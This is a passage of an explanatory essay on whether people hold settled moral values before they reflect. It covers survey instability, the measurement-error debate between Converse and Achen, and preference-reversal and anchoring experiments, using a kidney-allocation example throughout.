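# Whether people have settled values on hard questions before they reflect

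## What it means to have a settled value before reflecting

A question is hard, in the sense used here, when a person's own concerns support more than one answer. Examples are whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Most people still answer such questions. Economists have usually assumed that the answer reports a preference the person already had. Many psychologists think people form the answer when the question comes up, and some philosophers hold that only careful reflection could settle what a person's values imply. This disagreement matters in practice because health services, environmental agencies and, more recently, developers of AI systems survey people on such questions and treat the replies as evidence of what the respondents value.

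A lay member of a hospital committee might have to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. Patient A would gain five years of life from the transplant, has no dependants and has waited seven years. Patient B would gain ten years, has two dependants and has waited three. (These figures come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which presented this pair to volunteers repeatedly over two weeks, along with the patients' weight and working hours.) On Monday the committee member picks A, because seven years is a long time to wait. On Thursday, with no new information, she picks B, because of the dependants and the extra years of life.

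### Why the answer might change

Several quite different things could have happened.

- She was not paying attention on one of the two days, and misread a figure or pressed the wrong button.
- She does not know her own values very well. She cares more about dependants than about waiting time, say, but had not noticed this on Monday.
- She changed her mind for a reason. By Thursday she had come to think that a long wait is mostly bad luck and gives a patient no special claim, and she would now call Monday's answer wrong.
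- She leans towards B, and random error sometimes tips her answer the other way, much as a bathroom scale gives slightly different readings for the same weight.
- She is indifferent. By her lights the two patients have equal claims, so either answer will do.
- There is no fact about which patient her values favour. She cares about waiting, dependants and years of life, and nothing about her fixes how much of one makes up for how much of another.

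All of these leave the same record, A and then B. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty with a larger group in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Some of their participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. The choices alone could not show whether these participants were getting tired, which a researcher would want to ignore, or working out what mattered to them, which a researcher would want to keep.

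Asking people for their reasons helps somewhat. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twenty people about kidney patients, four of whom changed their view of what was relevant while explaining it. One had dismissed a patient's future working hours, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. But the transcript doesn't show whether he noticed something he had cared about all along or started to care about it as he talked.

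Asking more carefully would help under only some of these explanations. If the committee member was inattentive, ignorant of her values or subject to random error, at least one of her answers may have been a mistake, and better questions could reveal it. If she changed her mind, both answers were accurate when she gave them. If there is no fact about which patient her values favour, neither answer was a misreport, and more careful questions could not reveal such a fact. Boerstler and colleagues describe a doctor who puts equity above efficiency one day and says the opposite the next, although nothing relevant has changed. They write that an observer would not know which policy the doctor really prefers, "if either".

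The hardest distinction to draw is between not knowing what one values and not having a settled value. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, found cases where people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. They present this as a challenge to the assumption that people know their own tastes. It is strong evidence against that assumption, but weaker evidence that people had no tastes to know. A person can fail to find her preference because it is hidden from her or because she has none, and the two may feel much the same to her.

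### Stability, determinacy, coherence and correctness

Discussions of whether people "really have" values tend to run together four properties.

A person has a settled, or determinate, value on a question if there is a fact about which answer her values support, whether or not she knows it. Her answer is stable if she gives it again when asked the same question and nothing relevant has changed. Her answers are coherent if they fit together across questions, so that if she puts x above y and y above z, she also puts x above z. An answer is correct if it matches the moral truth, supposing there is one. Experimenters can observe stability and coherence directly, since both are patterns in what people say, but they have to infer whether a value is settled, and they need a moral argument to show that an answer is correct.

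Stability can come from a habit. One of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed was torn between two patients and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", went by years of life gained. Suppose the committee member, when similarly torn, starts from whatever figure is at the top of the form, which happens to be waiting time, and adjusts a little for everything else. Psychologists call this anchoring, and the adjustment is typically too small. She will pick A every Monday and every Thursday for a year, but only because the form lists waiting time first.

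Anchoring can produce coherence as well. In six experiments, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that arbitrary numbers, sometimes taken from a person's own social security number, strongly influenced how much people said familiar products and simple experiences were worth to them. Their later valuations then varied sensibly with quality and quantity, as if they came from stable preferences, even though the starting level was arbitrary. According to MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics*, preferences are malleable at first and become "imprinted" once the person has made an initial decision. An imprinted preference might well count as settled from then on, but the anchoring results cast doubt on whether it was settled before the first answer. These results are for consumer goods, where people have less reason to resist an arbitrary number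 than they do when a patient's life is at stake.

In the opposite case, a person has a determinate value but reports it badly. For example, someone might fill in the survey on his phone while queuing for a train, even though he would give the kidney to B every time he thought it through. His answers vary because he is distracted, not because his values change, and he would answer more consistently in a quieter room.

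Either coherence or stability can also exist without the other. A committee member who ranks patients by waiting time on Monday and by life-years on Thursday is coherent on each day but unstable across the week. To illustrate stability without coherence, we can add a patient C, who would gain two years, has three dependants and has waited five years.

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependants | Years waiting |
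|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A person who favours whichever patient is ahead on more of the three counts will choose B over A (life-years and dependants), A over C (life-years and waiting) and C over B (dependants and waiting). She can give the same answers every week even though they form a cycle. One interviewee reasoned similarly, defending a choice by tallying three "pros" for one patient against two for the other, though he also gave some of the pros more weight.

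Whether a value is correct does not depend on whether it is settled. A bigot who ranks kidney patients by race may have stable, determinate and coherent views, but almost everyone would say he is wrong. A person with no view may toss a coin and pick the patient who ought to have the kidney.

### Ways of asking, and what they assume

Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state a preference or judgement. The committee member could choose between A and B. She could rate each patient's claim out of a hundred. Or she could say how long A would have to have waited for the two claims to be equal, which psychologists call matching. If she holds a ranking of the two patients, all three procedures ought to recover it. That requirement is procedure invariance: equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ordering. (A companion requirement, description invariance, is that rewording the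 options should not change the ordering either.)

The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, explains the idea with weights. Whether we compare two objects on a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale, the same one turns out heavier. Preferences often change order depending on how they are measured. For example, people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that this happens mainly because different ways of eliciting preferences produce different orderings, a failure of "procedure invariance", and that intransitive preferences could not account for the pattern.

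A failure of invariance in these experiments means that at least one procedure distorted people's answers or that they had no preference ordering to measure. We can't tell which from the failure alone. When a balance and a scale disagree, a technician can test both against a known weight, but there is no equivalent standard for preferences. Slovic adds that calling a gamble overpriced relative to people's choices does not make those choices their true preferences.

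A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent between them. They are incomplete if, for some pair of options, none of these is true. Economic theory has usually assumed completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, people in many everyday cases neither have nor need complete preferences.

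Incompleteness is easy to confuse with indifference, since a person may express no preference in either case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) offers a model that distinguishes indifference from conflict. Let a be the total weight of a person's reasons for option A, and b the total weight of her reasons for option B. If a + b is very small, she is indifferent. The paper's example is whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If a + b is large but the gap between a and b is a small fraction of it, she is in conflict, as she might be if the choice were between her mother and a thousand strangers. Suppose waiting time gives patient A a weight of 0.40, while dependants and life-years together give patient B 0.45. The total is 0.85 and the gap is 0.05. If she needs a gap of at least a fifth of the total (0.17) to decide,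 she is in conflict.

It is unclear from the model whether she is also unsettled. One could say that her values slightly favour B, because 0.45 is higher than 0.40, and that she merely finds the choice painful. Or one could say that a person who is torn doesn't have weights as exact as 0.40 and 0.45. Flanigan and Si do not claim that the person most prefers the option with the higher weighted total. A person can also feel torn while having a settled value. For example, someone may agonise over the mother and the strangers even though there is never any doubt whom she would save.

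Surveys that force a choice record a coin toss, a slight leaning and a firm conviction as the same answer. Analysts can't correct for this by assuming that undecided people choose at random. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh and colleagues let some people answer "flip a coin" when asked which patient should get a kidney. Neither dropping those answers nor splitting them evenly between the patients reproduced the votes of a group that had to choose.

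### One person's values

Whether one person has a settled value is a separate question from whether people agree, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. A town could divide evenly over patients A and B even if every resident gives the same answer each week with complete conviction. In another town, B could win by a wide margin even though no voter's values settle the question, because a line on the ballot nudged them all the same way. Flanigan and Si point out that conflict between people calls for a fair rule for trading off their views, whereas conflict within one person raises the problem of learning how she herself wants to reconcile her priorities.

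### Three umpires

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) used an old joke about three baseball umpires to set out the rival views of preference. An umpire rules on whether each pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic opens his article with this passage.

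Tversky and Thaler compare the umpire who calls them as he sees them to someone reporting a body temperature: the value exists, and the person perceives it, possibly with bias. On this view the committee member has a ranking of A and B, and at least one of her two answers was wrong about it. The umpire who calls them as they are resembles someone reciting the multiplication table. If people knew their values that directly, then unless she was indifferent, only a slip or a real change of mind could explain her switch between Monday and Thursday. That is hard to believe of anyone who has felt unsure about such a case. The umpire whose call makes the pitch a ball or a strike represents the view that people commonly construct their values while answering. On this view she constructed a value on each day, and neither answer is more faithful than the other to some earlier ranking.

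Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence favoured construction, but they were reviewing work on preference reversals, and the umpire joke leaves out some possibilities. An umpire might say that most pitches are clearly balls or strikes, and that only those at the edge are nothing until he calls them. Or he might say that the right call is the one he would make after studying the replay. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) contrasts an economic tradition that treats preferences as already there with an approach in which people construct them from the task and its context. It reports that most researchers believe in a middle ground, where consumers construct preferences when they are new to something.

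The comparison is also limited on moral questions, because Tversky and Thaler's umpires stand for views about a person's values, and moral truth may be separate from those. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, may believe that B ought to get the kidney. That belief is about the patients, and it leaves open whether the committee member's own concerns on Monday favour B, A or neither. The moral question could have an answer even if one person's values don't supply one, just as the number of stars in the galaxy is either odd or even although no astronomer leans towards either. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can still be entirely settled about who should get the kidney.

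Some views make it harder to separate whether a person's values settle a case from whether morality does. A person may care above everything about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If moral realism is true and the case has a right answer, her values do in a sense favor one patient, but only because of a fact outside her, and she can't tell from her values which patient it is. Other philosophers derive moral truth from what people value, or would value after reflection. On their view, if people's values don't settle a case, morality may not settle it either.

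## The view that people already have values and report them with error

Two different readings of a patient's blood pressure don't show that the patient has no blood pressure. Likewise, the committee member who switched from patient A to patient B may have had a view all along, which the question may have measured poorly. On this account, inconsistent answers show that it is hard to ask people about their values, or that people have had little practice with the choice they face.

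Political scientists have argued about this account since the 1960s, mostly using people's answers to questions about government policy. Many of those people knew little about the policies, so the questions were not always hard in the sense used here. But the same statistical problems arise with hard questions, such as when someone changes her mind about a kidney.

### Fixed opinions and coin tosses

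In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. He could think of only two explanations for this pattern. The first was that some people deliberately switched sides at every interview, which he dismissed as absurd. The second was that the public consisted of people with a fixed opinion, who always gave it, and people with no opinion, who answered at random. He called this the "black and white" model, and researchers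 came to call the random answers non-attitudes.

Suppose that 20 of 100 people have a fixed opinion and the other 80 guess at each interview. At the second interview, about 40 of the guessers switch sides and 40 repeat their answer by luck, so 60 people look consistent although only 20 have an opinion. At a third interview, the 40 who switched are equally likely to take either side. The 60 who looked consistent repeat their answer more often than they would by chance, because they include the 20 with opinions, but far from always.

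Converse tested this on a statement that the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. He chose it because it was abstract and because little had happened in those years to change the mind of anyone who had a view. The correlation between the 1956 and 1958 answers was 0.24. (A correlation of 0 means one answer is no guide to the other, and 1 means it is a perfect guide.) Under the black and white model, the correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers should have been 0 among people who had switched sides earlier and 0.47 among those who had not. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49.

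That is a very close fit for such a simple model. Converse concluded that fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on the issue. The model fitted the other issues less well, and he supposed that on those a small third group had genuinely changed their minds. He also found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, which suggested that the questions worked well enough for people who had an opinion to report.

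Converse noticed that a person who cared a great deal could also answer at random, if the considerations on each side balanced exactly. He rejected this possibility in a footnote because it would mean that one group had no doubts and everyone else was perfectly balanced, with nobody leaning 60 or 80 percent one way. This reply is fair for the question about electric power, which most respondents had hardly thought about. It is much less convincing for choices between kidney patients, because researchers can choose closely matched pairs, and someone who cares about both waiting time and dependants could easily end up near the middle.

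### True position plus error

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that Converse had blamed the public for the faults of the questions. People might have quite definite opinions and still struggle to match them to a vague statement and a short list of possible answers. Achen's model can be written as

observed answer = true position + error.

On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), a voter whose true position on foreign aid is 3.5 might answer 4 in one interview, an error of +0.5, and 3 in the next, an error of −0.5. Her support for foreign aid would seem to have fallen, although her true position had not changed.

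Errors like these lower the correlation between a sample's answers in two interviews. Suppose nobody's true position changes, and that true positions and errors each have a variance (a standard measure of spread) of 1. If the errors are unrelated to the positions and to each other, the answers have a variance of 2, half of which comes from true positions. Statisticians call this share the reliability of the question. The correlation between the two interviews is also 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives the correlation between the true positions, which here is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

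Nobody knows the reliability in advance, but three interviews are enough to estimate it. In the simplest version of the calculation (Achen's own differs in detail), error lowers every observed correlation by the same factor, however far apart the interviews are. Real change builds up over time, so it lowers the four-year correlation more than the two-year ones. The reliability is therefore the product of the two-year correlations divided by the four-year one. If the observed correlations are 0.45 from 1956 to 1958, 0.45 from 1958 to 1960, and 0.42 from 1956 to 1960, the reliability is 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.42, or about 0.48. Dividing each correlation by 0.48 gives the corrected figures.

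| Interviews compared | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 and 1958 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 1958 and 1960 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 1956 and 1960 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

In Converse's data, the time between interviews made almost no difference to the correlations, and when all three correlations are equal, the corrected figure is exactly 1. In this model, then, the pattern that led Converse to think most people were guessing is a sign that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Achen applied such a correction to Converse's data and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions.

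Two further points supported Achen. Converse had contrasted the public with members of Congress, about 18 in 20 of whom he expected to stay on the same side over two years, but the two groups had answered differently worded questions. For example, voters reacted to the statement about power and housing, while members of Congress said whether they approved of federal money for public housing. Achen also found that voters' characteristics predicted very little of the variation in their errors. If ignorant people had been guessing, the errors should have been concentrated among them.

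Converse had also pointed out that party loyalty was far steadier than opinion on any policy. The questions may explain part of this difference too. *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching*, a report for the American National Election Studies, disputes the common belief that party loyalty lasts longer than policy opinions, and notes that the belief rests almost entirely on two sets of interviews.

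But the correction has a serious weakness, which we can see by applying it to the imaginary 100 people. Twenty have fixed opinions and 80 guess. If the fixed opinions divide evenly between the two sides, the correlation between any two interviews is 0.2. The estimated reliability is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.2, and the corrected correlation is 0.2/0.2 = 1. The formula gives perfect stability for a population in which four in five people have no opinion, because it treats each guesser as someone whose true position is exactly in the middle and whose errors are very large.

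This is because the model assumes that everyone has a true position. It can estimate how steady those positions are if they exist, but a high corrected correlation is no evidence that they do. The model also doesn't separate error from real but temporary change. If the committee member sincerely comes to favour B for a few days and then returns to A, the calculation will count those days as error. The calculation also assumes that a person's earlier positions affect her present one only through the position in between. Long warns in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* that when this assumption fails, researchers can underestimate reliability and overestimate stability.

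### Who gives the unstable answers

Another way to deal with error is to average the answers to many questions about the same subject, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. If errors vary as much as true positions do, as before, a single question has a reliability of 0.5. An average of four questions has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and an average of 25 has about 0.96, provided all the questions measure the same underlying position.

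Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder applied this idea in 2008 by averaging people's answers across sets of questions, some with more than twenty. The averages were much steadier over time than answers to single questions, and politically knowledgeable people were only modestly steadier than the rest. They concluded that most of the public had stable opinions, at least on broad areas such as economic policy. This is probably the strongest evidence for the view in this section, because the stability appears in people's answers rather than being inferred from a statistical correction for error.

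But an average can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Suppose a man answers four economic questions on a scale from 1 to 7 with 7, 1, 6 and 2, and four years later with 2, 6, 1 and 7. His average is 4 both times, though he has changed sides on every question. Even where the average reflects something real, it is a general leaning, such as being fairly keen on government spending. That may not settle whether to build a particular housing project, just as caring about fairness to people who have waited may not settle who gets a particular kidney.

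Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, add that averaging reduces random variation whatever its source, including instability in the opinions themselves. They looked for a test that could separate unstable opinions from poor questions. A vague question should affect everyone to a similar degree, whereas unstable opinions should be more common among people with little to anchor their opinions.

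Earlier researchers had compared people by their general knowledge of politics, with mixed results. Freeder and colleagues instead used knowledge of where the parties or candidates stood on the issue in question. They counted people as having this knowledge only if they placed the more liberal party or candidate on the more liberal side in both interviews. American interviews from 1972 and 1976 included four questions, on taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minority groups. Averaging each person's answers to the four questions raised the correlation between the two interviews from 0.43 to 0.61. The correlation for averaged answers was 0.88 among people who had placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who had got none right. Across six such panels from the United States and Britain, the mean correlations for these two groups were 0.82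 and 0.34.

Attentive people might be better at answering surveys, so Freeder and colleagues also compared each respondent's answers across issues. A respondent's answers tended to be more stable on issues where she knew the parties' positions, but this knowledge made much less difference if she disagreed with her own party. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on a given policy issue. They also report that the public's answers are less stable than those of political elites even on identical questions, which removes Achen's objection to the comparison with Congress.

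These results are strong evidence against the claim that vague questions explain nearly all the instability, but weaker evidence against the idea that people have settled values. A woman may want poor families to be decently housed but not know whether public or private building would achieve it. Her answers about housing policy could then change repeatedly while her values stayed the same. This explanation is harder to apply to the kidney committee, because all the relevant facts about the patients are on the form.

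The respondents with stable answers don't clearly support the other view either. Freeder and colleagues leave open whether people choose a party because of their views or take their views from the party. If they take their views from the party, their answers may be stable only because the party's position has stayed the same. Abortion was one of a few exceptions, where people had fairly stable views even if they didn't know the parties' positions or disagreed with their own party. It is also one of the few issues in these surveys that most people would recognise as a moral question.

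### The same question a few minutes later

People's views can really change between interviews held years apart. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, mostly avoided this problem by repeating a question within a single survey. Typically, respondents chose between two imaginary political candidates described by a list of characteristics, answered several similar questions, and then saw the original pair again. This format closely resembles the choice between kidney patients. In an earlier set of surveys with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned having seen a question twice.

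Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of respondents changed their answer. In a study of reported vote choice from 1948, with interviews a month apart, the figure was somewhere between 11 and 33 percent. Both are below the 50 percent who would have switched if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

Jenke and King then looked for the cause of the switches. Better wording made no significant difference in any of four comparisons. Attention mattered a good deal. People who had only two seconds to answer switched about half the time, and those who reported being very preoccupied before the survey switched more often than those who were not preoccupied at all. But the rate of switching levelled off at about 22 percent once people had spent around ten seconds on the question. A quiet room might therefore help the committee member, but she might still change her answer.

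They attribute much of the rest to intrinsic human stochasticity, meaning randomness in the person rather than in the survey. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four separate offices. Anyone who wanted the better candidate as often as possible should have picked A every time, but about 45 percent split their votes. Across eight such experiments, on average about half the respondents chose partly at random. Psychologists have often found that people choose an option in proportion to the chance that it is the better one, which is called probability matching.

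This is good evidence that people can know which option they have most reason to choose and still not choose it consistently. Defenders of settled values can cite this inconsistency as a better source of error than Achen's vague questions. If a person gives her favoured answer with probability p each time, independently of her previous answer, she will switch between one occasion and the next with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is the same for everyone, a switching rate of 23 percent corresponds to a p of about 0.87. On that reading, nearly everyone has a clear leaning and occasionally departs from it.

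The same 23 percent would also appear if 54 percent of people never wavered and 46 percent tossed a coin, which is Converse's model again. Asking people twice cannot distinguish the two explanations. Jenke and King reject Converse's reading on other grounds. They argue that decades of surveys have produced systematic, repeatable findings, and that even determined persuaders usually fail to change people's minds. These points show that the public is not guessing about everything, but not that each person has a preference on each question. Their own model assumes such a preference from the start, defining it as a fixed fact about which option is better for the person. They also accept that lasting dispositions and judgements formed on the spot could produce the same survey answers.

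### Practice, feedback and things people have not tried

If people have values but are bad at acting on them, they should improve with practice. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but need experience to find out what they are choosing between and how to get what they want. When a task is new, their choices are impulsive and partly random. Repetition, real rewards and feedback make their choices steadier and more purposeful. Later, people start to take into account that others have been learning too. On this view, preference reversals and much else that looks like a lack of preferences are mistakes due to inexperience.

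The hypothesis is plausible for many ordinary choices. Someone who keeps overpaying for gambles will lose money and notice, and someone who orders the wrong dish will probably not order it again. But steadier choices after practice are not enough to confirm the hypothesis, since practice could also give people a preference they did not have before. A better test is to start two groups from different arbitrary prices. If people are discovering a value they already had, both groups should end up at a similar price. If each group stays near its own starting price, practice has only stabilized an arbitrary value. The results of Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's anchoring experiments look more like the second outcome. Plott could reply that the participants needed more practice and stronger incentives. That may be true, but unless he says how much practice is enough, no result could count against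 the hypothesis.

Moral choices also lack the feedback that Plott relies on. The committee member may learn how long patient A lived after the transplant and what happened to patient B, but no result will show her that she gave waiting time too little weight.

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, defended a different kind of prior value in 2008. He accepted that the setting of a choice often affects what people pick, but argued that many experiments make this more likely by asking for trade-offs that people find hard to judge, so people rely on whatever comparison is in front of them. He argued that people also have "inherent preferences", which are dispositions to like or dislike things regardless of how the options are presented. These may stay dormant until a person encounters the thing itself.

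The example in his title is a "medium" pillow. A shopper who has never thought about pillows may choose medium because it is between soft and firm, and would have chosen differently from another range. But whether her neck hurts in the morning depends little on what else was on display, and in that sense there was already a fact about which pillow suited her. She could not have reported it, and surveying her every week would not have revealed it.

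This is a real gap in the argument from unstable answers to absent values, but it is less clear how far the point applies beyond pillows. The committee member may have a dormant disposition to be moved by meeting patient B's children, and another to be moved by hearing about A's seven years on the list. Experience could bring out both, and they could still conflict. A person can judge a pillow by sleeping on it, but no comparable experience combines the committee member's reactions to the two patients into one, and she might react most strongly to whichever patient she met last.

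### Mixed considerations

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman pointed out in 1992 that "measurement error" had become little more than another name for unexplained variation. By most estimates it made up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question. They argued that it arose because most people have a mixture of considerations on each side of an issue, rather than a single ready-made opinion, and answer according to the ones that happen to come to mind.

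When interviewers asked people what they had been thinking about as they answered, many mentioned considerations on both sides, and these people tended to give less stable answers. This puts Zaller and Feldman between Converse and Achen, because the answers draw on things the person really cares about and so are not empty, but they are not faulty reports of a fixed position either. Looking back on the book in which he developed these ideas, Zaller (2012) traced its main ideas, including its account of top-of-the-head attitudes, to older studies, among them work by both Converse and Achen.

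Suppose the committee member has twelve considerations of equal weight, seven favouring patient B and five favouring patient A. Each time someone asks, three of the twelve come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. She will pick B about 64 percent of the time. If she is asked on two separate days, she will give different answers about 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. A colleague with eleven considerations for B and one for A will pick B every time, because at most one of the three that come to mind can favour A. Both are careful and well informed, and neither has changed her mind between answers.

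Jenke and King tested part of this idea by asking the same question before each version of the repeated choice, so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds each time. Instability hardly fell, which is evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which the preceding question determines what comes to mind. But one question determines only a small part of what a person might think of next, so much of the sampling of considerations could have continued as before.

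Under the sampling model, we could also define the committee member's "true position" as the balance of all twelve considerations, which is seven to five for B. Her answers would then be noisy measurements of a real quantity, and with enough repetitions we could recover it by Achen's method or by averaging. But the balance depends on which considerations she has picked up and how often each comes to mind. Several of the seven might be the same thought about B's children in slightly different forms. She may think the five on the other side matter more, or she may never have asked herself how much any of the twelve should count.

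## The view that values are put together when the question is asked

Psychologists who think people construct their preferences believe that, while answering, the committee member decides how much each consideration should count, and that her decision depends partly on the form of the question.

Slovic argues that people have no "master list" of preferences to consult when they face important, complex or unfamiliar choices, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment, so they form their preferences on the spot. He credits this view to John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who studied how people switch strategies to suit the task.

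On this view, the form of a question, such as a choice between two patients or a request to rate each of them, draws a person's attention to some features more than others. She then uses a strategy to combine the features she has noticed into an answer. The question in a different form would have drawn her attention to other features or led her to use another strategy, so she might have answered differently.

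Many strategies are simple. The committee member might go by the most important feature and ignore the rest, or start from a number in the question and adjust it. She might also disregard differences that seem minor until one option looks best in every respect. For example, she could decide that three years and seven years are both a very long time to wait, which leaves patient B ahead on everything she is still considering.

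### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence for construction comes from pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its expected value (the average result over many plays) is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its expected value is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

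Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students this pair and five similar ones and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it.

The students chose the safe bets about half the time. When they had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot in 83 percent of cases. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher in only 6 percent of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as those of students who didn't.

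Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people anchor on the amount they could win when they price a bet. A student might start at $16 for the long shot, subtract something for the poor odds and stop at $7. For the safe bet, he might start at $4, adjust very little and stop at $3.90. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number and can compare a 99% chance directly with a 33% chance.

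A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. The amount people could lose strongly affected their choices but not their prices, while how much more the long shot could win affected their prices but not their choices. In another experiment, one participant defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the possible winnings. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he said he had thought about the odds when choosing but not when naming a price.

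These results count against the idea that people report a fixed preference with random error. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person truly prefers one of the two bets and sometimes misreports it, and no rate of error could reproduce their data. The closest version of the model required reversals to be equally common in both directions, but one direction was clearly more common.

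A defender of prior values can reply that the errors are biased rather than random, perhaps because large prizes distort the prices while the choices remain accurate. This could be true, but the two measures should then be more closely related than they are. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where one pair of bets had equal expected values and gamblers chose each about equally often. The gamblers priced the long shot higher 88 percent of the time overall, and 87 percent of the time when they had chosen the safe bet. So for that pair, knowing which bet someone chose was almost no help in predicting which one they would price higher. If a settled preference lay behind both answers, it had very little influence on at least one of them.

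### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

Plott and a fellow economist, David Grether, set out in 1979 "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including the possibility that people had behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. In their own experiment, they offered some participants real money, let people say they were indifferent and controlled for the order of the tasks. Among participants who chose the safe bet, about 56 percent reversed when no money depended on their answers, and about 70 percent reversed when money did.

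Other economists raised the stakes, put the cash on a desk in front of the participants or let them trade the bets, and still found reversals. Slovic reports that researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One of the two studies he credits was an early version of Grether and Cox (1996), *The preference reversal phenomenon*.

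This gives some support to Plott's later hypothesis that people discover their preferences through practice. But a penalty for inconsistency only gives people a reason to make their choices and prices agree, and the penalty is the same whichever of the two they change.

Lichtenstein and Slovic showed how inconsistent preferences could lose a person money. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $3.90, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for $3.90. The student has lost $3.10 and has no bet, and the same trades can be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven people who had given conflicting answers like these in an experiment with real payoffs. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this trick. The other two refused,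 insisting that their original answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

### Why the form of the question matters

Tversky and colleagues traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to people pricing the long shot higher than their own choices implied. Someone might ask $7 for the bet, for instance, but choose $5 over it. Tversky and colleagues explained this by compatibility, the idea that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so people who are asked for a price give more weight to the prize.

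If this is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and two colleagues tested this with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. Matching units seem to explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

People give more weight to the feature they consider most important when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to make it as attractive as another, perhaps because that feature gives them an easy justification for their choice. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67 percent of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only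 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

This example is more relevant to hard moral questions than the bets are, because people care about both saving lives and using public money well. Something similar might happen with the kidney. Suppose the committee member thinks years of life gained matter most. When asked to choose, she picks patient B, who would gain ten years, over patient A, who would gain five. When asked how long A would have to have waited for the two claims to be equal, she thinks harder about waiting time and says six years. But A has waited seven, so this answer favours A. She could give both answers carefully on the same afternoon.

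### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

The anchoring experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* concerned how much people valued things rather than how they ranked them. Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Some of these answers could lead to a real purchase.

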